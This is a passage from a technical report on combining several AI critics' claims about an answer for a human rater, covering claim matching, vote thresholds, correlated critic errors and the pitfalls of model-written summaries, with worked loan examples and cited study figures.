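Merging too much hides a flaw. A rater who reads that the answer uses 12 months instead of 18 may check the interest, agree, and never look at the division. Merging too much also inflates votes, because the entry appears to have the support of all three critics although only B clearly reported the division. The false claim C2 now shares an entry with A2, so it gains a vote from a critic that said the opposite.

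Merging too little makes the list longer and hides agreement. In the example, A and B both found the interest flaw, but their claims appear separately with one vote each. A rule that shows only claims made by at least two critics would hide all six. Some code-review systems have such a rule. The one in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) merges comments that several reviewers made and removes those that only one made, so a missed match can delete a true claim.

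Missed matches also make research understate how much critics agree. If a matcher misses 10 of 100 flaws that two critics both found, the results will show 90 shared flaws and 20 that only one critic found. Some of the 1,027 valid comments in *AACR-Bench* that came from a single model may describe flaws that another model also found, particularly because the matcher never compared comments on different blocks of code. The description of the matching step includes no accuracy figure, so it is hard to know how many.

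Votes should count critics, not claims, because one critic can report the same flaw more than once. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) tested AI models on finding usability problems in screenshots of software. ChatGPT reported 30 duplicates and Gemini reported 8. A model sometimes reported the same defect under two design principles or in two screenshots of the same page. A developer who counts claims would mistake these duplicates for strong agreement among critics.

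### How one vague claim joins two flaws

The simplest way to form groups is to chain the matches, so that if claim 1 matches claim 2 and claim 2 matches claim 3, all three go into one group. But in the loan example, a model could reasonably match A1 with C1, and C1 with B2. Chaining would then put A1 and B2 together, although a direct comparison would have kept them apart.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with restaurants. One record lists a Sakura Sushi in Portland, another lists one in Seattle, and a third has only the name. The third record conflicts with neither of the others, so it matches both (with scores of 0.91 and 0.88), and chaining merges the two restaurants without ever comparing the Portland and Seattle records.

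The Walmart team tested three ways of grouping records on six public data sets. The baseline compares records with one central record per group and does not chain matches. The third method puts each record with its single best match. Before joining two groups, it compares up to three records from one with up to three from the other, and one rejection keeps the groups apart. The table gives F1, calculated over pairs of records, for four of the data sets.

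| Data set | No chaining | Chaining | Checking before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic records | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Place names | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Music recordings | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Five million personal records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining helped a lot on the bibliographic records, where the baseline had failed to join true matches, but it badly hurt results on the two largest sets. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when the baseline's precision is above 0.9. Their results don't quite support this, because precision on the place names was 0.994 and chaining still lowered F1. Checking before joining looks like the better default, though it also did worse than the baseline on the music recordings.

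A list of critics' claims is far smaller than these data sets, so a single bad match cannot chain hundreds of items together. But a bad match can hide a flaw in a group of only three claims. With so few claims, comparing every pair within a group takes little computation. *TransClean* (2025) uses such comparisons to find false links. It runs the matching model on pairs that are in the same group but that the model has not directly matched. If the model rejects many of these pairs, the group probably contains a false link.

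Another shortcut is to merge two claims and compare the merged entry with the remaining ones. According to *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), merging records this way can create matches that no single original record supports. An entry that mentions both the interest and the division would match almost any claim about months. Comparing new claims with only one representative claim from each group avoids this but tends to miss true matches.

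Vague claims, such as those that name no passage, need a closer match before they are merged. Pavani and colleagues require a higher matching score for records with few details, which raised the purity of the groups (roughly, the share of records grouped with the right ones) from 77.7% to 86.1% on the music recordings. But unlike a restaurant record, which belongs to one restaurant, C1 may refer to two flaws. The best option is probably to ask critic C which figure it meant. If that isn't possible, the developer can list C1 under both entries and mark it as vague, so that it doesn't merge the two flaws or count as a clear vote for either.

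### When critics disagree about the same passage

Claims that contradict each other should stay in separate entries. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of instruction files for coding agents, counts an AI comment as matching a human one only if it raises the same concern in the same direction. The human judge has to copy out the words that raise that concern. By this rule A2 and C2 don't match, because A2 objects to the remark and C2 relies on it.

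The rater should see the two claims side by side, with a note that they conflict. The claims should neither count as support for each other nor cancel out. At least one of them must be false, so the contradiction is worth checking. Here the rater can resolve it by glancing at the user's question.

Differences in severity are a weaker reason to keep claims apart. In *PRISM* (2026), 15 senior researchers and a model rated the same flaws from reviews of 25 papers. Their agreement on severity was only 0.33 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their ratings never differed by more than one step. A one-step gap between critics is therefore normal. A larger gap, such as "critical" against "minor", may mean the critics are describing different flaws, so the match is worth checking again.

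An entry that lists each critic's severity label gives the rater more information than an average would, because critics use the labels differently. In Song's experiment, critics from other companies labelled 70.0% of their correct claims "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of their false ones. Claude, reviewing its own work, gave those labels to 54.5% of its correct claims and 28.2% of its false ones, so its labels separated the two more clearly. Some of the "false" claims may be real faults that Song had not planted.

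Claims that propose different fixes for the same flaw can share one entry. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* accepts a match even when the proposed fixes differ, while *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of AI code review, requires both comments to call for the same type of code change. The looser rule suits a rater, who judges the answer but doesn't repair it. The entry should still list the fixes separately, since a critic can be right about a flaw and wrong about how to fix it. B1 correctly objects to the total, but its proposed £1,380 omits the £30 fee. Proposed fixes can also help with matching because they show what a critic had in mind. When Paina and colleagues merged the findings of repeated runs, they added each finding's suggested fix to its description before comparing it with the others.

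### How well matching methods work

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, need the same kind of matching to decide whether a critic has found a known flaw. Their matching methods differ a lot in how much they rely on location.

Song's program gives a claim 3 points if it names the same line as the planted error, or 1 point if it names a line within five lines of it. The claim also gets up to 4 points for the share of the error's keywords it contains, and 1 point if it reports the same type of error. A claim with at least 2 points counts as a match, so naming the same line is enough, whatever the claim says about it. Naming a nearby line and the same error type is also enough, even with no shared keywords. A rule like this would treat A1 and B2 in the loan answer as one flaw because they concern the same sentence. In Song's results, two critics that raised different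 objections to the same line could both get credit for the planted error, which would raise their recall and the overlap between them. The keyword score has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a correct claim that uses different words.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* matches findings to known bugs with rules first and uses a model for unclear cases. A finding counts as correct if it names the right file, is within five lines of the known bug and reports a compatible type (for example, "bug" matches "logic"). A finding in a file with no known bug counts as false. These rules settle about 70% of cases. If the file is right but the line or type is not, Claude Opus 4.6 decides, and it can award half a match. This saves money, but in the easy cases nothing checks the finding's description, so two different bugs a few lines apart could be counted as the same one.

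That paper also reports a drop in recall that a correct merge cannot produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone had a recall of 0.293, but when the researchers kept everything that either Haiku or a second model had reported, recall fell to between 0.195 and 0.226. Adding findings to a list cannot remove flaws that the list already covers. The paper may have counted matches differently for pairs than for single models, since it credits Haiku with 92 correct findings in one comparison and a total of 61 in another. Whatever the cause, the discrepancy weakens the paper's evidence that a second model mainly adds false claims.

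Nguyen and colleagues use both location and meaning to match every claim. First, the text of the planted error and the passage the critic quoted must overlap by at least 75%, ignoring spacing and capital letters. Then Gemini 3 Flash Preview rates from 1 to 5 how well the critic's explanation identifies the error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a match. In a test on 58 errors in mathematics papers, any overlap threshold between 60% and 90% gave 24 or 25 detected errors. Lowering it to 50% nearly tripled the number of pairs the model had to judge but added only two detections.

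At the 75% setting, 138 pairs passed the quote match, but the model credited the critic with only 25 errors. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some errors will have had several matching comments. Still, the gap suggests that critics often quote the faulty passage while complaining about something else, so a matcher based on location alone would merge many unrelated claims. The test varied only the quote threshold, so it gives little evidence on whether a rating of 3 is the right cut-off.

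Paina and colleagues ran the most thorough check of a matcher. It is also the closest to merging critiques, because it compares AI findings with each other rather than with known bugs. Experts confirmed 67 matches among 307 findings in three software projects. Over five runs, the filter and the judging model together had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 97.6%. All the errors involved three pairs for which it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both bugs. In a fourth project, Claude Opus 5, with access to all the code, agreed with the judging model on 98.9% of 452 pairs, and a person agreed with the judging model on the other five.

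These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary answers. Each finding came with line numbers, a code extract and a detailed description, and the researchers had partly tuned one threshold on the same projects. Critiques of an essay or of medical advice would give a matcher much less information. The figures also apply to pairs of findings, not groups. Paina and colleagues scored pairs because finding A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C. They still chained matches in this way to reduce 27,737 findings from ten runs to 7,472, and the accuracy of those groups is unknown.

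They used a stricter rule where a wrong merge would do more damage. To remove duplicates from their list of known bugs, they required a shared root cause, which removed only 44 of 2,501. A developer could help raters by making the same distinction, with a strict rule for counting votes and a looser one for placing related claims next to each other on the screen.

Other studies report fairly good agreement between models and people on whether a review has found a known flaw. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three human experts and three model judges each marked 100 code reviews, and kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs of judges. The judging model in *SWE-PRBench* reached 0.75 in its validation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies decided whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in research papers, and all three agreed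 in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. Models can share mistakes, though, and the researchers checked the process against a human on only one paper. In all three studies, the models had a clear description of the flaw to compare with the review, but a second critic may not provide one.

Checks of real merges tend to look for wrong merges but not for missed matches. In *One note in three*, a model grouped 618 findings about medical notes into about 265 distinct errors, with instructions to keep findings separate when unsure. A check of 24 merges found none wrong and two borderline. It did not measure how many matches the model missed because of the cautious instruction, so the true number of distinct errors may be below 265. To measure both error rates, a developer also has to sample claims that the model left separate, starting with those that point to the same passage.

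## Union, intersection and vote thresholds

After the developer merges the claims, each entry on the list records which critics reported it. The simplest way to decide what the rater sees is to show only claims reported by a minimum number of critics. Lowering this vote threshold from every critic (the intersection rule) to any one critic (the union rule) shows the rater more real flaws but also more false claims. How many more of each depends on how good the critics are and how often they make the same mistakes.

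### The formulas

Suppose n critics review an answer, each reporting a given flaw with probability p and making a given false claim with probability q. Their reports are assumed to be statistically independent.

The union rule misses a flaw only when all n critics miss it, and the intersection rule shows a flaw only when all n find it:

Recall of the union = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Recall of the intersection = p^n

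For a threshold of k of n, the developer adds up the chances of exactly k votes, exactly k + 1 votes, and so on up to n:

Recall at k of n = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j critics out of n. A vote threshold of k = 1 gives the union, and k = n gives the intersection.

The same formulas apply to false claims, with q in place of p. If critics could plausibly make M different false claims about the answer, the expected number on the rater's list is M times the resulting probability.

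### Three critics and ten flaws

Suppose an answer has 10 flaws and 20 possible false claims, and each of three critics independently reports a given flaw with probability p = 0.5 and a given false claim with probability q = 0.2. Exactly two critics report a flaw with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.375, and all three report it with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the two-of-three rule has a recall of 0.5. The rule accepts a false claim with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

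| Rule | Real flaws shown | False claims shown | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Union | 8.75 | 9.76 | 47% |
| Two of three | 5 | 2.08 | 71% |
| Intersection | 1.25 | 0.16 | 89% |

The union finds 3.75 more flaws than a single critic but also includes 5.76 more false claims. The intersection has almost no false claims but misses almost all the flaws. A two-of-three vote seems better than a single critic, since it finds as many flaws with about half the false claims.

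That result holds only when p is exactly 0.5. A majority vote raises probabilities that are above one half and lowers those below it. If each of three independent critics finds 70% of the flaws, a two-of-three vote finds 78%, but if each finds 30%, the vote finds only 22%. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä explain in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) that the Condorcet jury theorem guarantees better majority decisions only if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. Critics often find fewer than half the flaws. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 38.4% of the planted errors in an average review, and three independent critics of that quality would find about 33% under a two-of-three rule.

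Where voters are better than that, a majority vote can reduce both misses and false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) had models label online content as breaking a policy or not. A majority of three models caught more violations than the models did individually, and wrongly flagged acceptable content less often. But this was a yes-or-no question about a known policy, which is very different from finding an unknown flaw in an essay.

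### What a vote is worth as evidence

The same numbers give the chance that a claim is true. Before any critic votes, the odds are 10 to 20, or 0.5. A critic is 2.5 times as likely to report a real flaw as to make a given false claim (0.5 / 0.2), so each vote multiplies the odds by 2.5. Each critic who doesn't report the claim multiplies the odds by 0.625 (0.5 / 0.8). A claim with one vote out of three has odds of 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.49, which is a probability of 0.33.

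| Votes out of three | Real flaws | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.75 | 7.68 | 0.33 |
| Two | 3.75 | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| Three | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

When only one critic makes a claim, the other critics' silence is evidence against it, so the claim is less likely to be true in a larger panel. With five such critics, a claim made by only one has a 16% chance of being true, and with ten the chance is under 2%. A developer who adds critics and keeps the union rule is mostly adding claims that only one critic made.

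The results also depend on how many different false claims are possible. If each critic still makes four false claims but picks them from 200 possibilities instead of 20, two critics will rarely make the same one, and a claim with two votes is true 94% of the time. Critics that write freely should be closer to the 200-claim case, unless something steers them towards the same false claim.

### When some flaws are easier than others

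Real critics are not independent, partly because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose each critic finds each of five easy flaws with probability 0.9 and each of five hard ones with probability 0.1. A critic still finds half of the ten flaws on average.

| Rule | Recall, all flaws equally hard | Recall, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.875 | 0.635 |
| Two of three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
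| Intersection | 0.125 | 0.365 |

The union does worse because extra critics find few additional flaws. One critic already finds nearly all the easy flaws, and three together find only 27% of the hard ones. The intersection does better because all three critics flag a given easy flaw 73% of the time.

Requiring two of three critics to report a flaw doesn't change recall, but it changes which flaws the rater sees. The chance of showing an easy flaw rises from 0.9 to 0.972, and the chance of showing a hard one falls from 0.1 to 0.028. Of the five flaws the rater can expect to see, about 4.9 are easy. The rater could probably have found many of those alone, so a majority rule may match one critic's recall and still be much less useful than that critic's full list.

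*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found the same split when small models answered difficult science questions many times and the most common answer was used. Voting helped on questions that a model usually got right and hurt on the rest. It lowered accuracy on most questions, although average accuracy rose slightly from 34%.

The best test on written findings comes from benchmark auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models look for defects in 50 bioinformatics tasks used to test AI agents. Each model read the task's instructions, reference solution and scoring program. Human experts had separately corrected 17 of the tasks, and the researchers split those corrections into 24 issues. The last column of the table is calculated from the five models' individual recalls, which ranged from 33% to 54%.

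| Rule | Issues found | Recall | Recall if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 of 24 | 54% | |
| At least one of five | 20 of 24 | 83% | 95% |
| At least two of five | 15 of 24 | 63% | 73% |
| At least three of five | 11 of 24 | 46% | 39% |

The real models did worse than independent ones under the loose rules and better under the majority rule, as happens when some flaws are easy to find and others are hard. With only 24 issues, the exact gaps could be partly due to chance. Five of the 20 issues the panel found had only one model's vote, so a two-vote rule would have hidden a quarter of them. That rule would still have beaten the best single model, but a majority rule would not have.

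Taking the union left many findings to review. The five models produced 383 before duplicates were merged. Tu and colleagues checked the 272 that matched none of the experts' corrections and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real defects, which merged into five separate problems. The review took under an hour. The study cannot give a true precision for any of the rules because the experts' list was incomplete. For example, all five models flagged a defect that the experts had missed, in which a reference solution dropped two samples without the instructions mentioning it.

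### When critics share false claims

Voting filters out false claims much less effectively when critics tend to make the same ones. Suppose four of the 20 possible false claims are tempting, so each critic makes each of them with probability 0.8 and each of the other 16 with probability 0.05. Each critic still makes four false claims on average, but the rater now sees an average of 3.7 instead of 2.08 under the two-of-three rule, and 2.05 instead of 0.16 under the intersection rule.

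| Votes out of three | All independent | Easy and hard flaws | Easy and hard flaws, plus tempting false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Two | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Each cell gives the chance that a claim with that many votes is true. With tempting false claims, a claim that all three critics made is wrong about a third of the time, and a claim with two votes is only slightly more or less likely to be true than a claim with one. If the flaws were all equally hard to find and only the false claims were shared, a claim with three votes would be true 38% of the time, compared with 60% for a claim with one. The developer can't tell from vote counts alone which of these situations applies.

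All the judges on a panel can make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges found a contradiction that was not there, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. A panel of critics with the same habit would unanimously report contradictions that do not exist.

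Better models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time on one set of examples, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three votes from these models are worth about 1.4 independent votes.

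Agents that write reviews can also be unanimous and wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a hunt for security faults in which three agents read the same specification and all made the same mistake about a key's byte order. A stronger agent that had not seen their discussion caught it. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a real fault because they thought an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. An agent with a different task then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the fault later received an official vulnerability number. These cases show that unanimous agents can both accept an error and reject a real fault, but two cases cannot show how often either happens.

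Consensus can also miss correct answers that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites earlier work on AI-written code that calls this the "popularity trap", in which a vote discards correct answers that few models gave and keeps errors that many share.

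### Evidence from literature screening

Researchers who screen literature for a systematic review read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. A strict rule misses relevant studies and a loose one adds reading time, which is the same trade-off a developer faces when choosing a vote threshold. Screening votes are easier to count than critiques because every screener answers the same yes-or-no question about the same record, so nobody has to merge differently worded claims first. A critic has to come up with the fault itself, so if it doesn't mention one, it may simply not have considered it. Effects found in screening should go in the same direction for critiques, but may differ in size.

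The clearest figures for the union rule come from *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), in which several screeners judged the same 1,131 records for a review of how people interpret gaze. The screeners were the review's lead author, a team of four trained student assistants who divided the records among themselves, and AI models in seven separate runs. After full reading, the lead author judged 316 of the papers relevant. No single screener had kept all 316. The lead author had kept 477 records, 262 of them relevant, and GPT-5.4, which received the records in files of about 100, had kept 493, 261 of them relevant.

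| Pair, keeping whatever either one kept | Relevant papers kept (of 316) | Records kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author and assistants | 310 | 647 |
| Lead author and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| Lead author and Gemini 3.1 | 310 | 762 |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 295 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 276 | 548 |

Two runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 94 records, but both missed the same 40 relevant papers. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about nine. The second run added 55 records, of which 15 (27%) were relevant. Adding the assistants' choices to the lead author's list gave a similar rate (48 of 170, or 28%) but more relevant papers. Adding Gemini 3.1's choices to the lead author's list also contributed 48 relevant papers, but among 285 extra records.

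The intersection rule would have lost many relevant papers for every pair. The lead author and the assistants agreed on keeping only 212 of the relevant papers, or 67%, while the two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 247, or 78%. Similar screeners lose less under a strict rule and gain less under a loose one, as in the example with easy and hard flaws. Only 84 relevant papers were kept in all nine sets of decisions.

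These figures are biased towards some pairs. Figalová and colleagues read a paper in full only if the lead author, the assistants, Gemini 3 or the first GPT-5.4 run had kept it, so the 316 exclude any relevant paper that all four missed. The lead author also made every final judgement after screening the same records, which may have helped pairs that include the lead author.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026) studied vote thresholds in *SciLitBench*, which tested 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on a review of how researchers automate literature reviews. They built a "strong" panel from the five set-ups with the best F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. They built a "lenient" panel from the ten set-ups with the highest recall among those with precision of at least 0.2.

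In both panels, F2 rose and then fell as the threshold went up. The best threshold in the strong panel was three of five, which gave an F2 of 0.808, compared with 0.786 for the panel's best member. In the lenient panel it was nine of ten, which gave 0.803, compared with 0.749 for the best member. Models that vote yes easily need a higher threshold because each of their votes carries less information, so a threshold that works for one panel is a poor guide to another.

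To avoid missing papers, Zabaleta and Lin then combined the panels and kept a record if it had three votes from the strong panel or four from the lenient one. On their labelled test records, this rule caught every relevant paper with a precision of 0.275. Accepting a recall of at least 0.98 allowed a rule with a precision of 0.411, and accepting at least 0.95 allowed 0.450, so catching the last few relevant papers reduced precision by far the most.

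The perfect recall probably didn't hold outside the test. The labelled set contained only 52 relevant records, and the researchers chose the rule because it caught all of those in the test portion. When they applied it to 40,981 unlabelled records, it discarded 36,816. They checked a random 500 of the discarded records and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the rule would have discarded about 150 relevant papers while finding 1,767, a recall of roughly 92%, though an estimate based on two records is very uncertain. A developer who tunes a vote threshold on a small set of answers with known flaws should expect a similar drop in recall.

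When the models moved on to reading full papers, no panel beat Llama 3.3-70B, which caught every relevant paper at a precision of 0.910. But across 300 random groups of two to ten models, a majority vote averaged an F2 of 0.926, compared with 0.877 for the best single model in each group. Voting seems most useful when the developer has no outstanding critic.

Huotala and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compared nine models' decisions on 34,528 papers from 24 software-engineering reviews. Pairs of models had an average agreement score (AC1) of 0.864, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the models were not very accurate and missed about half of the relevant papers. The researchers conclude that voting among such models can gain little, because it needs accurate models that disagree.

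Most of the papers were irrelevant, and models can agree on those without sharing mistakes. But a rough calculation from the models' average precision and recall gives an AC1 of about 0.76 if their errors were unrelated, so they seem to share some. The researchers did not test voting rules directly. They note that two models can't outvote each other, so a pair is useful only for flagging disagreements or for keeping every paper that either one keeps. On a smaller sample, eight newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, and a majority vote among such models would probably miss even more.

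### When a lone claim deserves showing

A claim with one vote is usually the least likely to be true, but it can still be worth showing. Suppose finding a flaw improves the rater's judgement by B, and checking a claim takes resources C, including the rater's time. The claim is worth showing if its probability of being true times B is greater than C. In the example with three independent critics, a lone claim has a 0.33 probability of being true, so it is worth showing if B is more than about three times C.

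This condition is easy to meet when claims are quick to check. In the loan example, only critic B clearly reported that the monthly figure was calculated by dividing by 12 instead of 18. A two-vote rule would hide that claim, although the rater could check it with one division.

Rare expertise changes the probability that a claim is true. The calculation with votes counts every other critic's silence as evidence against the claim, which makes sense only if those critics could have noticed the flaw. If one critic has the user's question and the other two have only the answer, their silence about a missing fee is not evidence against the claim. The odds are then 0.5 × 2.5, and the claim's chance of being true rises from 0.33 to 0.56. The same applies when only one critic ran the code or looked up a source. In the gaze review, seven relevant papers had only one screener's support, and for six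 of them that screener was the lead author, who knew the subject best. The lead author also decided what counted as relevant, so this may overstate the value of expertise.

Hard flaws are another reason to be cautious about hiding lone claims. In the example with easy and hard flaws, only 15% of claims with one vote are true, but nine out of ten of those true claims identify hard flaws. The rater is least likely to find these flaws without help, so B is larger for them than for flaws that every critic reports.

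### Weighting votes and varying the threshold

Counting votes equally wastes information if the critics differ in reliability. If a careful critic reports 40% of real flaws and 5% of possible false claims, its vote multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 8. A less selective critic that reports 70% and 50% multiplies them by only 1.4. With prior odds of 0.5, and counting the other critic's silence as evidence, a claim made by only the careful critic is true about 71% of the time, compared with about 31% for a claim made by only the less selective one. Multiplying the odds is the best possible weighting for independent critics, but the developer has to estimate each critic's rates from answers with known flaws.

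Some models approve so readily that their approvals carry little information. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as validators of other models' output and found that they accepted at least 96% of correct outputs but rejected at most 25% of wrong ones. At exactly those rates, a rejection multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by about 6, while an approval lowers them by only about a fifth. A panel of such models would be nearly useless under a majority rule, because most members would approve most wrong answers, but a single objection would be worth reading.

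Weights can also account for shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes dividing the number of agreeing judges by the square root of the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix. Three unrelated judges score 1.73. The three frontier judges, with an average correlation of 0.56, score 1.19, which is less than two unrelated judges (1.41). This method suits errors that most of the panel shares. If the errors come from one group of similar judges, the paper instead counts only the votes from outside that group.

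In practice these refinements have added little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 human-labelled examples at a time to pick the best voting rule for each of eight sets of factual claims, and the plain majority won every time. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of AI code review, tested votes, averages, learned weights and several other ways of combining reviewers. The combination that did best on the tuning data only matched the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5% accuracy. The highest score of any method was one point better, which could be chance. Learned weights need many labelled examples, and they may add little when the critics make the same errors.

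The case for varying the threshold with severity is stronger, because it follows directly from comparing B with C. Suppose catching a serious flaw is worth five times the effort of checking a claim, catching an ordinary flaw twice the effort, and catching a minor one 1.25 times. The rater should then see claims whose probability of being correct is above 0.2 for serious flaws, 0.5 for ordinary ones and 0.8 for minor ones. With three independent critics, that means requiring one vote for a serious flaw, two for an ordinary one and three for a minor one.

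Some evidence suggests that claims of serious flaws are also more trustworthy. In *PRISM*, which compared AI and human reviews of research papers, the share of invented flaws ranged from about 3.6% for one AI reviewer to 16.2% for another, but all the invented flaws were minor. Song, however, found that critics from outside companies labelled more than half of their false claims "major" or "critical". Before lowering the threshold for serious claims, a developer should check how often the panel's severe labels are right.

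The developer should also keep the critics out of decisions about how much each kind of mistake matters. *When Policies Change Probabilities* asked four code-reviewing systems how likely a change was to fail, sometimes with instructions that one kind of mistake was ten times as bad as the other. The instructions changed the stated probabilities for the same code. All four systems led to better decisions when they estimated the probability with both mistakes treated as equally bad and a program then applied the ten-to-one weighting. A critic could likewise state what is wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is, without being told how many votes its claim needs.

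The thresholds still depend on the panel's real error rates. With the tempting false claims from the earlier example, one vote would still be enough to show the rater a serious flaw, but an ordinary flaw would need all three votes, and a minor flaw would never reach the rater.

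## Using a model to check, filter and summarise the claims

Vote counts record how many critics made a claim, not whether it is right. Before the rater sees the list, a model can check a claim by redoing a calculation or rereading the passage.

Developers use models at this stage in three main ways, each with a typical mistake. An aggregator combines the critiques, but it can change or lose a claim without any record of the change. A checker tests each claim separately and drops those that fail, but it can reject a true claim. A scoring model gives each claim or critique a number, which the developer uses to choose or sort them, but a bad score can place a serious flaw below minor ones.

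### Rewriting several critiques as one

*SWR-Bench* tests an aggregator called Multi-Review. The researchers ran an automated code reviewer several times on the same pull request (a proposed change to a program), pasted the reports into one prompt, and told a model to keep the valid points, discard the wrong ones and write a single report. The test used 1,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for about 950 corrections across half of the pull requests and none in the other half, so any comment on the second half counted as false.

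With Gemini 2.5 Flash, merging ten reports raised F1 by 43.67% and recall by 118.83%. The merged report's precision in the table is calculated from its F1 and recall.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 16.88% | 13.91% | 15.25% |
| Ten reports merged into one | about 17.1% | 30.44% | 21.91% |

The merged report covered about 289 of the requested corrections, compared with 132 for a single report. Precision barely changed, so false comments also roughly doubled, from about 0.65 to 1.4 per pull request. Ten separate reports would have contained nearly eight comments per pull request, including repeats, so the aggregator shortened the material considerably. It is unclear how many true comments it dropped, because the researchers compared the merged report with single reports, not with a plain union or a vote over the same ten.

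Merging five reports gave an F1 of 20.48%. Going from five to ten added only 1.4 points, while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of reports, so the researchers recommend five. Five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.0037 per pull request and slightly beat a single report from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost $0.0059 and had an F1 of 19.38%. Five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 23.84%. Running the critics in parallel takes about 39 seconds, and merging five reports took another 13.

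Merging reports from different models also raised F1. The different models had 36 correct findings in common and five runs of one model had 27, so changing the model may not have varied the reports much more than rerunning the same model did. Those counts also depend on how many findings each model makes, so they are weak evidence against mixing models.

True precision is probably higher than 17%, because the test counts a real flaw as a false comment if no human reviewer mentioned it. The figures may also be less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reports, merged them and decided which comments matched the human requests, although its decisions agreed well with those of human experts.

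### Grading the claims before merging them

An earlier method, MultiCritique, separates judging from rewriting. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it to produce training data for critics.

1. Four models (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) each review the same answer. They receive a description of the task, a list of criteria and, except for mathematics and code, a good reference answer.
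2. Each model writes its critique as a list of units. A unit covers one flaw and gives its location, a description, a suggested fix, the criterion it breaks and its severity.
3. GPT-4 reads all four critiques and puts every unit into one of seven quality categories.
4. GPT-4 writes the final critique, merging the accurate units and correcting or leaving out the bad ones.

To test whether merging helped, Lan and colleagues trained the same small model on merged critiques and on critiques from each of the four models alone. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' critiques out of 10. The model trained on merged critiques scored 5.17, compared with 5.07 for the one trained on GPT-4's critiques and between 4.84 and 5.01 for the others. GPT-4 had also been one of the four critics and had written the merged critiques, so a lead of 0.1 in its own grading is weak evidence that merging helped. In a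 more independent test, other models used the trained models' critiques to revise their answers to mathematics and coding problems. They solved 20.9% of the problems with critiques from the model trained on merged critiques, and between 17.5% and 19.0% with critiques from the rest.

GPT-4's grades were also unreliable for pairing better critiques with worse ones for reinforcement learning. The researchers checked each pair by having four small models revise the answer 32 times per critique, and kept the pair only if the critique with the better grade also led to better revisions. Training with this check raised the small model's score from 5.71 to 6.07, while training without it lowered the score to 4.84. A developer can check a single claim in a similar way, by having a model apply the suggested fix and seeing whether the answer improves. If the claim is that the loan total should compound,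 the fix would contradict the user's question.

### How an aggregator spoils a list

A summary can be short and confident but worse than the list of claims it replaces. For example, an aggregator might turn the six claims about the loan into this paragraph: "The answer uses 12 months instead of 18 and mishandles compound interest. The total should be £1,380, so the user should put aside £115 a month."

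The paragraph merges too much. The division flaw is no longer distinguishable from the remark about months, and critics A and C now seem to agree about compound interest when they contradict each other. The £115 is a mistake that no critic made. The aggregator calculated it by dividing £1,380 by 12, which repeats the assistant's error. The £1,380 is copied correctly from critic B, but it omits the £30 fee.

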